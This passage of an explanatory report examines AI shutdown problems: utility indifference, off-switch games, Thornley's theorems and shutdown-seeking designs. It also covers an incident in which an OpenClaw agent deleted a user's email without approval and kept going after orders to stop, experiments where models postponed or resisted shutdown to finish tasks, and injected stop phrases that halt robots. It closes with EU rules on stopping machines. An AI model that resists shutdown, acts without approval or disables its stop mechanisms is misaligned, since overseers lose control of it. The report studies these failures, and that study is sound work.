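Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagines a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The threat achieves little if the AI can take control of the detonator or the person. Armstrong instead proposes making the AI indifferent to whether it is destroyed, so that it gains nothing by taking control of either.

In the version that Soares and colleagues analyse, the agent receives compensation when someone presses the button:

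Score if nobody presses = task score

Score if someone presses = shutdown score + compensation

Compensation = expected task score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if someone does

In the first row of the table, the compensation would be 10 − 4 = 6. If the task were worth 1,000, the compensation would be 996. The agent therefore expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button, and it won't give up any of its task score to change the chance of a press. Once someone has pressed the button, nothing the agent does can change the compensation, so it gets the most points by shutting down properly.

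The same compensation removes any reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a construction project and writes the software for the heavy machinery. Suppose it takes a little extra work to make the machines stop safely on command, and a shutdown in which they keep running has a terrible score:

| | Machines obey the stop command | Machines ignore it |
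|---|---|---|
| Task score if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| Shutdown score if someone presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if someone presses | 99 | 100 |

The agent leaves out the stop function because doing so gains it one point whether or not anyone presses the button. Lowering the shutdown score would not change this, because the compensation would rise by the same amount. For the same reason, the agent would not spend a minute repairing a broken button, and it might take the button apart if it needed the wire.

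A robot arm has no reason to protect or disable the switch that stops it when its cell door opens. This does no harm, because people design the switch, test it and replace it when it wears out. The same arrangement could work for an indifferent agent if people maintained its stop mechanism and the agent had no means of changing it. But an agent that writes control software or starts other agents is doing part of the cell designer's job, so someone else would have to supply and test the stop function for everything it builds.

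Utility indifference can also give the agent a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose the agent earns 10 points if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5. It could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected task score without a shutdown would be 10. The compensation would make a shutdown worth 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, which raises its expected score from 5 to 10 without changing how the coin lands. An agent managing a shop could similarly arrange to be shut down in every week with poor sales.

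Soares and colleagues think a different way of reasoning about hypothetical outcomes might fix the coin problem. They consider the neglected stop function harder to fix, because it follows from the compensation itself.

### Deferring to a person who may know better

An indifferent agent learns nothing from the fact that someone wants to stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead describes a robot that treats a press of its off switch as information about what a person wants. The robot aims to serve that person's interests but isn't sure what they are. It can act immediately without consulting the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off for a score of zero. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

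Suppose an agent is about to delete some files that look obsolete. It estimates a 90% chance that this is worth +10 and a 10% chance that someone still needs the files, which would make it worth −20. Deleting them at once has an expected value of:

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7

A supervisor who never made mistakes would allow the good deletions and stop the bad ones, so deferring would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the supervisor makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth:

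0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.1 × (−20) × e = 9 − 11e

This is more than 7 only if e is below 2/11, or about 18%. If the supervisor errs more often than that, the agent expects to do better by bypassing them.

Of the 11 points in the formula, nine come from stopping good deletions and two from allowing bad ones. A supervisor whose only mistake was allowing bad deletions would never give this agent a reason to act alone, because even approving everything is worth 7. Stopping too many deletions can therefore do more to weaken the agent's reason to defer than stopping too few.

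The agent's confidence also matters:

| Agent's estimate that the deletion is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring | Highest error rate at which it defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 − 13e | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | 0% |

The agent acts on its own estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose it is 99% sure when it should be 70% sure, and the supervisor errs 10% of the time. The agent deletes the files at once, which is worth 1 point on average, when deferring would have been worth 5.7. Overconfidence therefore weakens an agent's reason to listen to a supervisor when it most needs one.

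Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a more realistic supervisor, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and find the same pattern. They accept that bypassing a person is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a robot that learns from the preferences a person states. When the person can make mistakes, the robot will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain what they want. But designers can't simply make a robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then ask about everything. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes such a robot as too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that the loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

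It is usually better to reduce the supervisor's errors, for instance by showing which files the agent will delete and who last opened them. Delay also matters, although the game does not include it. If waiting for an answer reduces the payoff by one point, the limit in the example falls from 18% to 9%.

The agent also has to learn from people in the right way. Soares and colleagues had raised this objection a year earlier. They imagine an agent that aims to maximise people's inner satisfaction but is uncertain what satisfies them. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better. It would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it drugging people, because its uncertainty doesn't extend to whether satisfaction was the right goal.

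Ryan Carey develops the objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). CIRL is the broader theory behind the off-switch game. A shutdown button is a last resort for an agent that has already refused a correction, so it shouldn't depend on the programmers having specified everything else correctly. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module whose code people can verify, and thinks it could feasibly be combined with CIRL. Robot cells already keep shutdown separate from the task program, with a safety system that stops the arm whatever the program commands.

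### Thornley's theorems

In 2024 Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about why it is hard to make an agent both useful and easy to shut down. In plain words, they are:

1. An agent that prefers what happens when nobody presses its button will try to prevent a press. An agent that prefers what happens after a press will try to cause one.
2. An agent that distinguishes between outcomes well enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.
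3. The more patient an agent is, the more it may be willing to pay now to control the button later.

The first theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent has consistent preferences, plans by working backwards from later choices, and cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

An agent that values future reward much less than immediate reward can lack a reason to block its shutdown button. Suppose each future hour of running is worth one point before discounting, and blocking the button loses the agent five points now. If each hour counts half as much as the one before, the future hours together are worth 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 point, and blocking isn't worthwhile. If each hour counts 90% as much as the one before, they are worth nine points, so the agent blocks the button. Making an agent less patient would also make it less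 useful, because long projects require patience.

Thornley proposes an agent that has preferences only between outcomes of the same length. It prefers whichever of two five-hour runs achieves more, but it has no preference between a two-hour run and a five-hour run.

Having no preference between two options differs from being indifferent between them. Suppose an agent is indifferent between collecting one coin in a shorter run and two coins in a longer run. Adding a third coin to the longer run should make the agent prefer it. Thornley's agent prefers three coins to two in the longer run, but has no preference between either outcome and one coin in the shorter run. Its designers therefore don't have to balance the value of running against the value of shutting down, which utility indifference requires.

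Thornley and colleagues have tested the idea on agents that collect coins in small grids, where pressing a button makes the game last longer. The reward shrinks when an agent keeps choosing the same length, which encourages it to vary its choice. Thorstad describes their two measures, neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each available length. Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of the length it chose. The trained agents scored close to the maximum on both.

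Thorstad objects that this measure of usefulness misses a large loss. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game and 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent always extends the game and collects 100. A neutral agent extends it half the time and averages 50.5, yet both receive the maximum usefulness score. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax and notes that the researchers acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

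The size of the loss depends on who controls the running time. If only the operators can extend a run, a neutral agent can do its best in whatever time it gets. The loss appears when the agent has to keep itself running, for example by recharging a battery. A neutral warehouse robot would have no reason to recharge just to extend its run, so its operators would need to handle recharging separately. It would also have no reason to repair its shutdown button, since the repair would leave less time to collect coins, however long the run.

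### Ranking the stop command above every task

Another approach is to make obeying a stop command more important than anything the agent could achieve by continuing. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) first considers a bonus for doing what the person has asked, whether that is to shut down or keep running.

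The agent has to value shutdown when someone has asked for it, and not otherwise. Benavoli and colleagues warn that an agent may not learn this from examples of people's preferences. If the examples don't record whether the person had asked for a shutdown, the agent learns only whether people preferred shutdown more often than not. It may then always try to cause its own shutdown, or always try to prevent it.

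Programmers could give an agent a bonus for obeying a shutdown command, but no finite bonus is large enough for every situation. If the bonus is 100 points and each task is worth 10, an agent with three tasks left would obey, but one with 11 left could earn 110 points by ignoring the command. An infinite bonus would make the agent value good and poor work equally, because infinity plus 5 is the same as infinity plus 10.

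Benavoli and colleagues give the stop command lexical priority. The agent first compares how well each action obeys the command, and uses task scores only to break ties. No number of tasks can outweigh the command, and when nobody has asked for a shutdown, the agent still chooses the action with the best task score.

Absolute priorities are hard to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so an agent that ranked "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive. Benavoli and colleagues reply that a stop command is clearer than a moral rule and that its consequences are easier to predict. When an aircraft's autopilot shuts down, for example, a qualified pilot can take over. If no qualified person is available, other equipment has to bring the system to a safe state.

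The Nagoya crash shows how much this reply depends on the surrounding equipment. Two pilots were in the cockpit when the autopilots disconnected, but the tailplane was almost fully nose-up and they lost control. Soares and colleagues raise a similar difficulty for an agent that has started constructing a building. Stopping its machines at once could endanger people nearby, while dismantling the unfinished work could keep parts of the agent active for days. Giving a stop command priority doesn't settle which of these the agent should do. For agents that handle payments, developers could make each transfer either finish or reverse before the shutdown takes effect, but they would have to build this in before anyone needs to stop the agent.

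An agent may also be uncertain whether its stop mechanism works. In the model, the agent chooses whether to obey a stop command. A real agent might be 99.99% sure that the mechanism works, and one more test might raise this to 99.991%. If the agent put obedience, both present and future, before everything else, it would always have a reason to run another test before starting work. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behaviour "at all costs" could waste valuable resources in this way.

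In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) tries to fill the gap that utility indifference leaves. The agent has five separate goals: waiting for human approval, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task. It adds up the five weighted scores, with weights so different that doing the task can't outweigh waiting for approval, telling the truth or avoiding irreversible effects. Finite weights are enough because Nayebi caps the task score.

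Unlike an indifferent agent, this one loses points if it makes the off switch less likely to work. However, the single-round version of the rule penalises any change in that likelihood, so read literally, it would also discourage the agent from repairing a broken switch. Penalising only decreases would avoid this, but the agent would have no reason to make repairs without a further reward.

Nayebi proves that the agent meets most of the criteria of Soares and colleagues in a single round, and extends the guarantee to several rounds and to agents that create copies of themselves. If the agent learns its goals imperfectly, the chance of a violation stays within a limit that depends on the size of the errors. Nayebi also shows that accepting correction does not guarantee good results, because an agent can wait for approval every time and still do harm if the people approving its actions choose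 badly.

### Agents whose main goal is to shut down

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers making shutdown the agent's main goal and useful work its secondary goal. The agent works inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments, with a simple shutdown button between the inner and outer ones. The inner sandbox is just strong enough that an agent able to break out of it would be worrying. An agent that can't break out does its work because it can't reach the button, while one that can break out presses the button and shuts itself down.

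The design needs to give the agent an easy way to use each dangerous ability to trigger its own shutdown. For example, the developers could set up a public website and shut the agent down as soon as anyone visits it. An agent that gained unrestricted web access, or learned to manipulate people into visiting pages, could then achieve its main goal of being shut down immediately, without doing anything else.

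Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson made an earlier case for agents that seek shutdown in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024), describing the shutdown as a tripwire that reveals dangerous abilities. They consider the objection that such an agent would manipulate people into shutting it down, and argue that the problem is not so serious. Conitzer would give any agent capable of manipulation an easier way to reach the button. But an agent may not need much skill to get itself shut down, since it could produce useless or offensive answers until its operators gave up. To remove this incentive, the operators would have to keep a misbehaving agent running, even though the off switch is there to stop one.

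Conitzer discusses several other objections:

| Objection | Conitzer's reply |
|---|---|
| The agent could do damage on its way to shutting down, or create other agents to make sure it stays off. | Make a quick, harmless shutdown part of the goal, and make the button the easiest way to achieve it. |
| It could spend all its time trying to escape instead of working. | Arrange the task so that giving up after a short attempt is clearly the best choice. |
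| People could come to depend on it before it finally finds the button. | Use puzzles that an agent either solves at once or never solves. |
| After a shutdown, developers could strengthen the inner sandbox and carry on. | There is no technical remedy. Other safety methods that rely on shutdown have the same weakness. |

Conitzer also gives an informal proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous agent. The proof assumes that every dangerous combination of abilities has a weaker version that is enough to escape the inner sandbox, and that developers test an agent at that intermediate level before building a stronger one. It also assumes that this agent presses the button immediately and that the developers then stop building stronger agents.

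A pressure valve on a boiler works because engineers know the pressure at which the boiler will burst and can set the valve to open well below it. Developers have no comparable measure of how close an AI system is to being dangerous, and its abilities may not grow in a predictable order. Conitzer presents the idea as one tool among others, and the proof shows how much developers would need to know in advance.

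### Is shutdown as hard as the theorems suggest?

Thorstad doubts that these arguments establish a serious risk of catastrophe. He asks whether an agent would resist shutdown when continuing to operate would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparable permanent loss. This is much narrower than asking whether agents ever resist.

Thorstad argues that Thornley's first theorem leaves out the effect of being asked to shut down. His dog would rather eat something disgusting it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A shutdown request could similarly change an agent's choice in two ways. The request is evidence that continuing may be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes may object to ignoring it even if the consequences are otherwise the same. The second possibility contradicts Thornley's assumption that the agent doesn't care about interference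 for its own sake.

Thornley argues that it would be difficult to train agents to dislike interfering with their shutdown buttons. Thorstad replies that such training would be necessary only if agents were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. He accepts that agents won't always do what people want, but considers this very different from ignoring an emphatic warning of disaster.

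Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which suggests that trained agents are likely to avoid shutdown in new situations. The theorem assumes that training is equally likely to produce any goal that fits the training examples, whatever that goal implies in new situations. He points out that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is also unlikely to steal an albino one. However, he agrees that current training may include too few shutdown requests.

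In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) argues that an agent that wants to maximise human welfare would have no reason to harm humanity, but might still gain by influencing the few people who can override it. If 1,000 people among eight billion hold that power, any loss to their welfare is a tiny part of the total. Clark limits the argument to agents that treat their goal as settled and don't expect oversight to correct their mistakes. An agent that values correction has a reason to leave its overseers alone. Clark also says the argument doesn't cover Thornley's proposal, because the argument assumes an agent that can rank every pair of outcomes.

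Thorstad's first point, that a shutdown request is evidence of harm, depends on how often people ask for a shutdown when nothing is wrong. Suppose an agent thinks continuing has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a disaster. Continuing is worth −10,000 points if it causes a disaster and 10 points otherwise. The agent's supervisors would ask it to stop in 90% of the cases where continuing would cause a disaster.

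| How often supervisors ask when nothing is wrong | Chance of disaster after a request | Expected value of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% of the time | about 0.9% | about −79 |
| 1% of the time | about 0.09% | about +1 |

The agent shuts down in the first case but carries on in the second, because routine requests have made each request weaker evidence of danger. Most stops in a factory are routine, and a technician who halts a system to replace a part isn't claiming that its last action was wrong. An agent that obeyed only because a request suggested danger could therefore become less reliable the more often people serviced it.

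This weakness doesn't affect Thorstad's second point. An agent that gives enough weight to people's wishes would stop for maintenance as readily as for an emergency, without needing to know the reason. The theorems can't show whether training produces such agents, so that has to be tested on actual models.

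## AI agents told to stop: refusal or misunderstanding

In February 2026, an AI agent kept deleting Summer Yue's email while she messaged it from her phone with increasingly urgent orders to stop. Yue was the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, where she worked on making AI systems behave as people intend. The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to email and other services, and it was running on a Mac mini.

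### What happened to the inbox

Yue had tried the agent on a test inbox for weeks and come to trust it with small tasks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." Willison (2026) reproduces this instruction from her posts and a screenshot of what followed.

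The real inbox was much larger. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that when a conversation approaches this limit, the software replaces older messages with a summary. Yue wrote that her instruction disappeared at this step. If the summary kept the request to sort the inbox but left out the condition, it would have turned a request for suggestions into permission to delete.

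The agent began issuing commands to move old email to the trash. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the commands continued. She then ran to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb", as Krebs on Security (2026) quotes her, and ended the processes by hand. The OECD incident entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

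Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that when Yue later asked the agent what had happened, it replied that she had a "right to be upset" and added her approval rule to a file that survives compaction. 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox* reports that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake".

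The lost instruction explains why the agent started deleting without approval, but not why it continued after 6:01, because the orders to stop were new messages that came after the instruction was lost.

### Why typing "stop" did not end the run

If a whole chat message matches a phrase on a fixed list, OpenClaw aborts the run without calling the model. It passes any other message to the model as text, which the model has to interpret.

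According to Tom's Hardware, readers told Yue that a plain "stop" was already on the list of stop commands. Her longer messages apparently were not. The notes for version 2026.2.24, released just after the incident, add "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" (OpenClaw, 2026). They don't mention Yue, but their example of acceptable punctuation is her last message in capitals, followed by three exclamation marks. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* now lists all three of her orders.

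The match still has to be exact. This prevents a message such as "don't stop until you find the invoice" from ending the run, but a frightened user has to remember the right words.

A message that isn't on the list may also reach the model late. By default, OpenClaw currently shows it to the model after any running tools have finished and before the model's next decision, so a command already deleting a batch of email would finish first. Other settings either hold new messages until the run ends or abort the run whenever one arrives.

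The published accounts don't establish which setting Yue used. The model may not have received her orders in time. It may have taken "do not do that" as an objection to one command, or it may have given the deletion task more weight than her order. The OECD entry's AI-generated summary describes the agent as ignoring her orders, which assumes that the model had received them.

Ending the process works regardless of how the model interprets a message, because the operating system closes the program that passes text to the model and carries out its commands. But Yue had to reach the computer to do this.

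The fixed stop phrase is like a control circuit device in a factory. It can work quickly, but it depends on software and doesn't prevent the agent from starting again. Ending the process is closer to opening the main switch, but without a padlock to keep it open. The stop phrase may also miss background processes that the agent has started. Under OpenClaw's instructions, users end these by asking the agent to run a command, so the stop again depends on the model.

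### Ambiguous instructions or resistance

Yue's case can't show whether the model would have resisted a clear order. In 2025, Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that models in some controlled tests had obstructed a shutdown that would have kept them from finishing a task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind then investigated the cause.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes the lab's version of the experiment, in which a model requested maths problems one at a time and had to submit all its answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that the next request would shut the model down. If the model complied, it would never submit its answers.

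Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made that next request. A model that first tried to submit the answers it already had therefore failed the test, even if it did nothing to prevent the shutdown. They ran each version 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Version of the test | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning of a shutdown | 7% |
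| The model must comply if a shutdown message appears | 84% |
| Shutdown takes precedence over every other instruction | 100% |
| Shutdown takes precedence, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown comes only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

With the precedence instruction, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, 500 for each model. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the models had been unsure which instruction took priority, and that the experiment was poor evidence of a drive to survive. The result in the fourth row supports their conclusion, because a model that valued its own survival would have had the most reason to resist in that condition.

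Even so, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The result also depends on the wording. Palisade's clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it, and when Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried them, they worked less well than Google DeepMind's. Part of the improvement came from explaining how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, treating inaction as the way to accept a shutdown.

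In the comments on the post, a critic accepted the numbers but disputed the explanation. The critic argued that the models had worked out that avoiding shutdown would help with their task, but had given explicit instructions more weight, and that developers can't write an instruction for every situation where that reasoning leads to harm. One of the researchers replied that a reason tied to one task is different from a general tendency to avoid shutdown, and that the experiment gave no evidence of a general tendency. The critic answered that the narrow reason was already the worrying one, since it applies to almost any task.

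Both sides can therefore explain the results without a survival drive, but they disagree about how far the behaviour would generalise to other situations. A model that obstructs a shutdown to finish its maths is resisting in the sense used here, whatever it would do without a task.

The second row of the table comes closest to separating resistance from misreading, because the model had already been told to comply. It still failed to comply in 16% of runs, and its written reasoning in those runs referred to completing the task or saving its progress. However, in 89% of them the reasoning also mentioned that the shutdown message might be part of the challenge. The model disobeyed without mentioning that possibility in only about 18 runs in 1,000, too few to show whether it was resisting or misreading the instruction.

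### Stop requests inserted into recorded work

ShutdownMod removes some of this doubt by letting the model check whether a stop request is genuine. Biyani and colleagues inserted stop requests into recorded software tasks, and the model receives each record as if the work were its own. It can stop, postpone, refuse or ask for a check of the request's signature. Any command it issues to continue the task counts as a failure to comply, but the test system blocks the command.

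Because the method needs only a record, researchers can apply it to new tasks without designing a new scenario. Biyani and colleagues used two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and SWE-chat, a collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. The command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 produced the most failures:

| Model | Failed to stop, with signature check | Failed to stop, without it | Stopped for a request planted in a file or query result |
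|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

The fall from the second column to the first supports Rajamanoharan and Nanda's view. The signature check came with instructions that named the trusted operator and explained how to respond. Together, the check and the instructions removed most of the failures for most models, so it is unclear from the figures how much of the improvement came from the signature itself.

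Some responses were clear misreadings. When told that it had used 95% of its budget and must stop, Kimi responded, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget", treating the order as a deadline.

Other failures are harder to explain this way. On SWE-chat, 61% of the failures came after the model received confirmation that the request was genuine. In one benchmark test, Kimi verified a scheduled shutdown, then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted". In about 26% of the SWE-chat failures with a labelled reason, the model put the task ahead of the request, and in 21% it treated the request as suspicious. In another 18.5%, it accepted the request but chose the option to postpone, which looks more like a mistake about the controls than resistance.

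Another AI model assigned these labels, and a stated reason may not be the real cause. The failures after confirmation were rare, at about 0.9% of all SWE-chat tests, but they show that better information about who is asking doesn't prevent every failure.

The type of request provides a further clue. In the main tests, models failed least often when the request said the team had cancelled the task and would not use the changes. Such a request removes most of the reason to finish, much like the condition in the last row of Google DeepMind's table. On SWE-chat, the failure rate was 0.3% for cancellations and 2.7% for a direct order to stop. In the runs without signatures, however, models complied most readily with an order from a human overseer.

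Without the signature system, the models neither stopped nor formally refused in 77% of their failures. An operator who watched only for refusals would miss these cases, and would see something like what Yue saw on her phone.

The low rates in the first column call for some caution because two other AI models judged the benchmark records very likely to be tests, and a model that detects a test may behave differently. They judged the SWE-chat records about as realistic as transcripts of actual use, and four of the seven models never failed on those records. But a model that kept its operator from ever sending a request would pass all of these tests. Biyani and colleagues also studied only goals given by the task, not goals the model might have acquired in training.

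### Stopping when nobody with authority asked

The last column of the table shows the opposite error, stopping for a planted request. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely missed a genuine request but stopped for most of the planted ones, while Qwen missed almost half of the genuine requests and stopped for none of the planted ones. DeepSeek did fairly well on both, so the trade-off does not always hold. The planted requests were few and all used the same wording.

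False stops also affect robots. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) simulated a household robot run by a language model that received images, a task and a transcript of nearby speech. They added short phrases to the transcript that resembled safety warnings or orders to stop. When they used the five most effective phrases and no defence, four models halted in 68% of tests on average.

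Telling the models to treat all audio as unreliable cut this to 12%. But it also made them disregard real dangers, and their retained response to these fell below 7% in every case. One model seldom halted under this instruction but kept acknowledging the warnings instead of doing its task, although it often did this without any warning too.

Steinberg and Gal found no instruction that let the model reliably tell false warnings from real ones. A transcript doesn't prove who spoke, and without a reading from the motor, the model can't check a report that the motor is overheating. The study covered only defences written into the model's instructions, so it doesn't rule out others, such as voice authentication before the text reaches the model.

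A designer who can't improve the information has to choose which error to accept. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 stop requests, and apply the rates without signatures for two of the models in the table:

| | 900 genuine, 100 planted | 100 genuine, 900 planted |
|---|---|---|
| At Gemini 3.1 Pro's rates | 36 missed, 81 false stops | 4 missed, 731 false stops |
| At Fable 5's rates | 207 missed, 3 false stops | 23 missed, 28 false stops |

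In the first case, Gemini's rates are better unless a false stop is more than about twice as bad as a missed one. In the second, they are better only if a missed stop is at least 37 times as bad as a false one. The example assumes that the rates would stay the same for other wordings and tasks, which they may not.

A factory's emergency stop is designed to allow unnecessary stops rather than risk missing a necessary one. Anyone who can reach the button can press it without proving their authority, because an unnecessary stop usually just reduces production, while a missed one can kill someone. The button's location limits who can reach it. An agent that reads web pages and incoming email is exposed to text from people anywhere, so if it stopped whenever a sentence sounded like an order to stop, strangers could halt it repeatedly.

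Designers can reduce both errors by giving stop commands their own channel. OpenClaw ends the run when it matches a stop phrase in the user's chat, however the model interprets the phrase. The same phrase in an email doesn't trigger this mechanism, though the model might still choose to stop after reading it. For a robot near people, a physical button can serve the same purpose, provided it works outside the language model. The robot can still respond to spoken warnings, and bystanders who can't reach the button depend on it doing so.

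## What laws and company rules require of a stop

Companies that build AI agents mostly decide for themselves how people can stop the agents, but makers of factory machines have less freedom. On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, will replace a 2006 directive and extend their obligations to machines that change their own behaviour. Unlike the US lockout rule, which binds employers, the regulation binds manufacturers, so it affects how a machine works before any plant buys it.

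### Machines that change their own behaviour

The regulation has special rules for machinery with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", which would include a robot that keeps learning after delivery. Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space. It must be able to record data on its software's safety decisions, and the data must be kept for a year. The machine must also be correctable at all times so that it stays safe.

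Two further rules apply to all machinery. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Once someone gives a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.

These rules prohibit some kinds of resistance more clearly than others. If the software at the robot-loaded press learned to ignore the gate switch, it would plainly break the rule on stopping. But it could learn to rest the arm across the doorway without breaking that rule, because the arm would still stop when the door opened. It also wouldn't break the limit on movement if the doorway lay within the arm's defined space. A regulator would have to rely on a more general requirement that people can safely reach every area where they need to intervene.

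The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving" or specify who must be able to correct the machine, or how quickly. One manufacturer might give the plant's technician a switch that restores the original settings, while another might send a corrected program the next day. Both could claim that correction is possible at all times, but only the switch would help a technician while the machine is misbehaving. If current technology can't fully meet any of the regulation's requirements, the manufacturer only has to come as close as possible.

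### Isolation, restart and remote supervision

The regulation's isolation requirements are similar to lockout. Every machine needs clearly marked devices that cut it off from all its energy sources. The devices must accept a lock if reconnecting the energy could endanger someone, or if workers can't always check that the energy is still off. Some circuits may stay connected to hold parts or protect information, provided the manufacturer takes special steps to keep workers safe. This exception could cover a magnetic gripper holding a blank or a robot that would lose its programs in a power cut.

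The restart rule is looser. A machine may normally start again after a stop only when someone deliberately operates a control, but in automatic mode it may restart by itself if this doesn't lead to a hazardous situation. The driverless forklift in Washington State restarted by itself, and its manufacturer might have argued that this was safe because the manual told workers to trigger the emergency stop first. That argument would be weak under the regulation, which requires manufacturers to allow for misuse that results from "readily predictable human behaviour". A manufacturer could easily predict that a worker would pull a strip of plastic off a stationary vehicle without doing so.

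Where machines work together, the stop controls must also be able to stop related equipment that would be dangerous if it kept running. After Wanda Holbrook's death, the trailer-hitch line received a program that stopped all three zones when anyone opened a door. The requirement favours that program.

For autonomous mobile machinery, such as driverless forklifts, the regulation introduces a remote supervisor. The supervisor doesn't have to watch constantly, but the machine can't operate unless the supervisory function is active. That function only lets the supervisor stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state.

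These commands are allowed to work only while the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or indirectly, and the machine's protective devices are operational. This restriction is sensible for a start command, but read literally, it also disables the remote stop when a camera fails, which may be when the supervisor most wants it. A designer could solve this by treating a lost view as a loss of supervision, so that the machine stops by itself.

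The regulation doesn't define "safe state" either. Lowering the forks would normally make a forklift safer, but at the bottling plant it killed the worker beneath them.

### A stop button for high-risk AI

The Machinery Regulation covers machinery and related products, including software that performs a safety function for a machine, so an agent that only handles email or payments falls outside it. The EU's AI Act covers AI software more broadly, but its stop requirement applies only to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for certain listed uses, such as remote biometric identification, and AI that serves as a safety component in some regulated products. An agent that sorts its owner's email would probably not count as high-risk.

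The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people who oversee a high-risk system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to override or reverse its output.

Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, objects in *The Law of Stop* that such requirements rarely settle who may stop a system and when, what a safe state is, how to deal with resistance, or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. The clause doesn't mention restarting or require anything like a lock, so a developer could argue that a typed command such as OpenClaw's stop phrase is enough, even though the agent could start again immediately.

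The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union passed an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, partly because technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have published only the standard on quality management. Developers therefore still lack an official standard for an adequate stop procedure.

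If a company has sold one unit of a high-risk system before the rules apply, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

Under the amendment, the AI Act's high-risk rules also no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. Until the new requirements apply, a robot that learns must meet the Machinery Regulation's existing rules on stopping.

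### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

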